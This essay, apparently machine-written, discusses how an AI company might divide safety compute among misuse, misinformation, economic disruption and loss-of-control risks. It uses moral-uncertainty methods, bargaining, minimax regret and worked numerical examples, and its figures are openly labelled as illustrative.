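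The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. With simple majority voting, a theory with 60 percent of the delegates could take the whole budget. To avoid this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, which gives the minority something to bargain with.

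Rethink Priorities later turned the idea into an online tool that lets users choose the delegates and the decision rule. The rule can greatly change the allocation. If 60 of 100 delegates represent one theory, a majority vote could give that theory all the compute, while dividing the budget by seats would give it 60 percent.

Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examined a more exact version in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They used a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. For two theories, it picks the division that maximises

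(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

Here *u* is how good the outcome is according to a theory, *d* is how good things would be without an agreement, and *p* is the person's confidence in the theory. The formula needs no common unit, because if the first theory used units a thousand times smaller, every option's score would rise by the same factor and the best option would stay the same.

The formula divides the compute 60 to 40 between two theories held with 60 and 40 percent confidence if each theory calls for the whole budget, returns are constant under both, and neither gets anything without an agreement. It also yields the trade in the monitoring example. Each team gets 10 points from separate spending, and both gain 6 points under the joint plan. If only one team switches, that team is worse off.

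The method's weak point is that the split depends on what each theory would get without an agreement. Suppose a grantmaker has equal confidence in the two theories, so the formula would normally give each 50 percent. If the first would get half the budget even when talks fail, and the second would get nothing, the first ends up with 75 percent. In a company, the fallback is usually last year's budget, so this rule would favor teams that already have a large share over teams working on a new danger.

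The result can also depend on whether bargaining between the theories covers the whole year's compute or one project at a time, since bargaining over each project separately leaves less room for trades. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that bargaining seems less likely than maximizing expected value to let an improbable theory with enormous stakes determine every decision, but they still tentatively preferred expected value overall.

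For a company, bargaining is probably more useful for checking a budget than for calculating one. Once the company has a draft, it can ask people who hold each worldview whether there is a change they would all accept. That catches missed trades without requiring anyone to write down a number for each theory.

### Hits-based giving

Some grantmakers accept that most of their projects will fail. Karnofsky called this hits-based giving, and ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares it to venture capital, where a few successes pay for many failures. The fund, which supports work on AI risk, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but that could have a huge effect if they don't.

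Suppose a company can fund ten long shots, each with an independent 10 percent chance of preventing 100 units of harm, or ten safe projects that prevent 8 units each. The long shots prevent 100 units on average and the safe projects prevent 80, but there is a 35 percent chance that all ten long shots fail.

Reducing variance is a weak reason for an altruistic company to move compute to projects with lower expected returns. An investor might reasonably choose safer projects, because losing one's savings usually hurts more than doubling them helps. But if a company prevents two similar outbreaks, the people saved from the second benefit as much as those saved from the first. The company's work is also a small part of the world's effort, so a bad year for its projects makes little difference to the total.

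There are better reasons to spread compute. Returns diminish, and the company can run several small projects to learn which deserves more. A complete failure could also make a safety team lose its budget, and with it future work. But these benefits affect expected results, so the company should estimate them directly instead of diversifying by habit.

*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who focuses narrowly on delaying or averting unaligned superintelligence. If the premises are right, this makes sense for a small donor, because other people fund the other causes and one donor's money hardly lowers the marginal return on the chosen one. This reasoning applies less to a large company, which may use up the best projects on a single risk and is the only company that can put classifiers on its own traffic.

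The main difficulty with hits-based giving is estimating the chance of a hit. The threefold gap between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving appeared in this kind of grant. GiveWell also pays for evidence to improve later choices. In 2025 it made 18 such grants, worth about $39 million, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. A company's pilot projects would serve the same purpose.

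### What doesn't carry over to a company

Unlike most foundations, an AI company has a financial stake in which causes it supports. Training that makes a model more honest may also attract subscribers, while a study of the jobs replaced by the company's products may embarrass it. Staff who draw the curves or set the exchange rates may favour the honesty training without noticing. Coefficient Giving suspects a mild bias towards its own in-house work and tries to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations suggest. A company's bias is probably stronger, so it should include outside recommenders and publish the reasons for its largest choices.

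Foundations can also choose when to spend their money, whereas a company can't store this month's chip-hours or use next year's chips today. A foundation can keep money for a better opportunity, and SFF has let recommenders vote to hold funds for a later round. Coefficient Giving is spending more in 2026 because it expects more money for global health in future, although it warns that this money may never arrive.

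A five-month grant round would therefore be far too slow for compute. The company could keep a simple funding bar, check it weekly and lower it whenever chips sit idle. It could also copy the fast grants that SFF and Lightcone Commons use alongside their main rounds. On Lightcone Commons, a grantor with a small personal budget can fund a project at once, and if the next round supports the project, the grantor gets the money back from that round. A company could let trusted researchers assign small amounts of compute on the same day, then renew the allowances of researchers whose choices the main process later supports.

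Foundations also receive proposals from outside. For a set of rounds in 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and its recommenders had about 200 proposals to choose from. A company gets most of its proposals from its own staff. If it employs 200 alignment researchers and three economists, it will get many more proposals on loss of control than on economic disruption, and the S-process can't allot compute to a project that nobody has proposed.

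Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the total will soon exceed $1 billion. These grantmakers have learned not to wait for proposals, and much of their work is creating projects, such as by finding people to start new organisations. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back that work, but that the foundation also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

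A company with hundreds of millions of dollars of safety compute could run into the same limit. It should pay a few people to look for projects on the risks that its own staff neglect, and invite outside researchers to apply for compute. Some of those projects will also need money for salaries, so the company would have to find it outside the compute budget or pair the researchers with a foundation that can pay them.

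## A worked division under two sets of values

Suppose a company has 100 units of safety compute and divides them using the logarithmic rule from the section on marginal returns. Giving *c* units to a risk with weight *w* and existing effort *b* then prevents *w* × ln(1 + *c*/*b*) units of harm. The weights and existing efforts below are invented to show how the method behaves and are not estimates of the real risks.

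Two groups at the company agree on the facts but have different values. The first group (View A) gives most weight to catastrophes that could end civilisation, and the second (View B) to harm that people suffer now or will suffer within a few years.

| Risk | Existing effort | Weight, View A | Weight, View B | Compute, View A | Compute, View B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10 | 30 | 35 | 29.5 | 40.8 |
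| Misinformation | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.6 | 31.3 |
| Economic disruption | 20 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 23.5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 60 | 10 | 68.9 | 4.5 |

To work out View A's division, the company adds its 100 units to the 45 already in place. The weights total 100, so each point of weight should get 1.45 units. Economic disruption should therefore have 7.25 units, but it already has 20. The company can't take any of those back, so it gives economic disruption nothing and repeats the calculation for the other three risks. They share 125 units and have a combined weight of 95, or about 1.32 units per point. Misuse should have 39.5 units in total, of which the company supplies 29.5.

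Under View B, every risk gets some compute, even loss of control, which has a weight of only 10. The first unit of compute spent on loss of control prevents 1 unit of harm, compared with 0.69 for the last unit spent elsewhere. Under View A, economic disruption gets no compute because the first unit spent on it would prevent only 0.25 units of harm, compared with 0.76 for the last unit spent elsewhere.

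The two allocations also overlap more than the weights suggest. Under both sets of values, misuse receives at least 29.5 units, misinformation at least 1.6 and loss of control at least 4.5. The company could assign these units, about 36 in total, immediately and debate only the remaining 64.

### Two compromises

The company could average the two sets of weights and divide the compute once. Or it could divide the whole budget separately under each set of weights and then average the two divisions.

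| Risk | Averaged weights | Averaged divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 37.1 | 35.1 |
| Misinformation | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Economic disruption | 5.4 | 11.8 |
| Loss of control | 40.8 | 36.7 |

Averaging the divisions and averaging the weights differ most on economic disruption, which already gets too much effort under View A. If existing effort could be moved elsewhere, View A would mean taking 12.75 units away from economic disruption. Averaging −12.75 with View B's 23.5 gives 5.4, the same as averaging the weights. But a division can't include a negative amount, so View A's figure becomes zero, and averaging the divisions ignores how far below zero it would have been. The other differences follow because the extra units for economic disruption have to come from the other areas.

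Averaging the divisions resembles worldview diversification, but giving each group its own budget would produce a different division. Suppose each group controls 50 units and knows how the other will spend its share. The View A group puts everything into loss of control because it knows the View B group will put compute into misuse. The result is 23.1 units for misuse, 18.6 for misinformation, 8.3 for economic disruption and 50 for loss of control. Misuse gets less than either group would have given it with the whole budget. A company that uses separate budgets should therefore set aside a common pool for work that both groups value before it divides the rest.

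### The choice of scale

Making both sets of weights add up to 100 is a moral choice. Under the logarithmic rule, it means doubling all the world's work on the four risks would do the same good on either view, about 69 units. Someone who holds View A might reject this. If human extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations, the same doubling might do ten times as much good on View A as on View B.

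View A's weights would then be 300, 50, 50 and 600. Its division would stay the same, since only the ratios between weights matter. But averaging these weights with View B's gives 31.1 units to misuse, 4.2 to misinformation, none to economic disruption and 64.8 to loss of control, which is close to View A's own division. The average of the two views' divisions would not change.

A company should average the two views' weights only if it can defend putting them on a common scale. If it can't, averaging the two budget divisions is safer, though the company still has to justify giving each view half the influence.

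### Minimax regret

Regret is the value lost by choosing one allocation when another would have been best. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose worst regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. The rule doesn't require the company to say how likely each view is to be right.

If the company follows View A and View B is right, it prevents 75.6 units of harm. It could have prevented 133.4, so its regret is 57.8.

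| Choice | Regret if View A is right | Regret if View B is right | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow View A | 0 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Follow View B | 81.7 | 0 | 81.7 |
| Use averaged weights | 14.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Of the three divisions compared, the one based on averaged weights has by far the lowest worst regret, but it isn't the exact minimum. A search over all possible divisions finds a minimum of about 16.6, with 37.4 units for misuse, 17.8 for misinformation, 6.7 for economic disruption and 38.1 for loss of control. Each share is within 3 units of the averaged-weights division, so averaging the weights is good enough here.

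The rule ignores probabilities even when the company has a reasonable idea of them. If the company were more than about 73 percent confident in View A, following View A would give a lower average regret than using averaged weights. Regret also depends on the common scale. If View A's weights were ten times as large, following View B when View A was right would produce a regret of 817 units, and the rule would give a division much closer to View A's.

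An option nobody would choose can also change the result. The averaged divisions have regrets of 19.3 if View A is right and 15.0 if View B is right, so they narrowly lose to averaged weights, whose worst regret is 19.0. Suppose the board rules out the division that follows View A completely. The best remaining option under View A is the averaged-weights division, so the company now measures regret under View A from there. The worst regret of the averaged divisions falls to 15.0, while that of averaged weights stays at 19.0, so the averaged divisions win. A company should treat a gap as small as the original 0.3 as a tie.

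Gan uses minimax regret to choose fixed shares of compute for capabilities research, safety and customers before anyone knows how safety research works. The model includes 13 possibilities, such as safety research being weak or its findings failing on stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the chosen shares leave the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than an informed choice from the same options would. Almost all the regret comes from safety work spilling over into capabilities. In the main case, finding out in advance whether this spillover exists would eliminate the worst regret, which is 5.9 points, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

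A company dividing compute among four risks could use the same test to decide what to investigate first, by looking for the unknown that causes most of the regret. This may not be the one its staff argue about most. Low regret doesn't mean low risk. In one of Gan's cases, where the danger continues after AI reaches its most advanced stage, the chosen shares leave a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

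### How existing effort changes the split

The next table starts from the averaged weights and changes one estimate of existing effort at a time. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Change in existing effort | Misuse | Misinformation | Economic disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 16.8 | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Economic disruption: 20 to 10 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 37.3 |
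| Economic disruption: 20 to 40 | 39.2 | 17.7 | 0 | 43.0 |
| Loss of control: 10 to 20 | 40.4 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 34.3 |
| Misuse: 10 to 100 | 0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 |

Economic disruption's share of the compute changes by the largest proportion when an estimate is wrong by a factor of two. It gets two and a half times as much compute if existing effort is half the original estimate, and none if existing effort exceeds about 26.5.

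The tenfold error for misuse matters far more. A company could easily make this error by counting all security industry spending as existing effort, and would then give misuse nothing. But the security industry can't run classifiers on the company's own traffic, and its work on bank networks does little to stop someone asking a chatbot about pathogens. The company should count only work that could substitute for its own, and divide misuse into smaller problems if the amount of such work differs between them.

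### How compute elasticity changes the split

Compute elasticity matters only where it differs between risks, and the evidence in earlier sections suggests it is lowest for misinformation and economic disruption. The next table uses elasticities of 0.5 for misuse, 0.2 for misinformation and 0.1 for economic disruption, and varies the figure for loss of control. These numbers are also invented. The table keeps the averaged weights and treats the original figures for existing effort as existing compute.

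| Elasticity for loss of control | Misuse | Misinformation | Economic disruption | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67.4 | 9.3 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.3 | 5.2 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 0.8 | 33.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 64.1 |

The allocation to loss of control changes by about 41 units, more than any allocation changed in the previous table. The low figure might suit a company whose alignment research depends on a few people with good ideas, and the high figure might suit one whose AI agents can do most of that research. A company that doesn't know which description fits it has another reason to run a pilot of automated research.

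Accounting for elasticity also removes much of the disagreement about economic disruption. With an elasticity of 0.5 for loss of control, misuse gets 69.5 units under View B, misinformation 17.7 and loss of control 12.7. Economic disruption gets none, despite its weight of 30, and would get compute under View B only if its elasticity rose above about 0.15. People who care most about workers should therefore press the company for staff, data and money rather than compute.

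The zeros shouldn't rule out analysing how people use the company's models at work. The formula treats new compute as more of the work that others already do, but outside economists can't do this analysis without the company's data. The company should therefore assess the project separately.

### Floors

A floor guarantees each risk a minimum share, which protects a company that has chosen the wrong weights. The table shows what would happen to a company that followed View A with a floor.

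| Floor for each risk | Harm prevention lost if View A is right | Harm prevention gained if View B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 units | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| 25 units (an equal split) | 40.8 | 49.9 |

The small floor diverts very little compute because View A's allocation to misinformation was already close to it. It also keeps a few people working on each risk, so the company isn't starting from nothing if that risk grows.

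The case against floors is that the company doesn't need them. If it is unsure about its weights, it can average them, which gives every risk in the example more than 5 units without a floor. If it is sure of them, a floor moves compute away from where it would prevent the most harm.

Floors can also waste compute. With a $500 million budget, a 10 percent floor would give economic disruption $50 million of compute, hundreds of times the estimated cost of analysing a million conversations a day. Managers might then think the floor had dealt with the risk and refuse to hire the economists the team needed.

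A floor for each risk would also need definitions as hard to evade as those Westover and Sheffield want for capabilities work. The compute for a monitor that reads conversations, for example, could count towards misuse, misinformation or loss of control. Larsen and Dean warn that misclassification can distort compute accounts even when nobody means to deceive, because people adjust their work and labels to suit the measure.

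Fixed shares also don't adjust as the danger rises and falls. Lifland and colleagues criticise constant limits on capabilities research because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable. A constant floor could similarly give a risk too much compute in quiet years and too little in a crisis.

These objections are strong against a floor of 10 percent but weaker against 1 or 2 percent. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting their minimum share for all transparent safety research at about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. They would raise it to perhaps 25 percent once it was producing safety progress without too much capabilities progress. A company could apply the same test to each risk by choosing a floor it would accept wasting. Each team should lose any hours it hasn't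 claimed by the end of the week, but keep its staff even if it leaves hours unused.

### Reserve and review dates

Beyond the floors, the company could keep a few percent of its compute in reserve if moving compute from existing projects would be slow.

Reviews need good records. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and notes that its 6 percent figure for safety relied on best-effort labels. Larsen and Dean's fortnightly accounts could supply better figures if companies also labelled their safety jobs by risk. A full review every three months would give projects time to produce results, and weekly changes would be only for idle chips and urgent needs.

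Some events, such as a serious incident or a model passing a danger threshold, should trigger an early review. Lifland distinguishes rules that always apply from rules that depend on a condition, and notes that some conditional rules rely on ad hoc judgements not written down in advance. Written triggers are better for a safety budget, because a manager under commercial pressure can otherwise find a reason to wait.

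A trigger can still come too late. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and a larger share after that. On ptd's very rough assumption that danger doubles every five points, models at the trigger would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra, which scores 169. By one estimate, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything at a score of 210, only five points higher than the trigger. ptd concedes that the proposal isn't enough and defends it as something companies might accept. A company setting its own triggers could start much earlier and raise the share in smaller steps.

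Someone outside the safety teams should approve the changes. Gan reports that six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026, under a White House accord, to have a board committee oversee the results of their safety controls. The accord doesn't specify any compute for safety research, but the same committee could approve the split and record its reasons.

### When to move compute

A reasonable rule would be for the company to move compute when a measured return halves or doubles, and to ignore changes of a tenth. Suppose the averaged-weights division is in place and new evidence lowers the weight of loss of control by a tenth. To reach the new best division, the company would move about 3 units elsewhere and prevent only about 0.1 more units of harm, a gain that an interrupted training run could easily cancel out. If the weight fell by half, the company would need to move 20 units and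 would prevent about 3.7 more units of harm.

Returns should mean reductions in harm. Gan similarly measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the danger, not by publications or evaluation scores. A team shouldn't get more compute for publishing twice as many papers unless those papers made a dangerous outcome less likely.

This rule favours work on misuse, because its returns are easier to measure than those of alignment research. If the company moved compute only towards measured success, it could gradually abandon research on loss of control without any evidence that the research was failing. It should therefore treat a missing measurement differently from a poor result. An alignment project without a good measure could keep its compute until an agreed date and use part of it to find a test that would show whether the work was succeeding.
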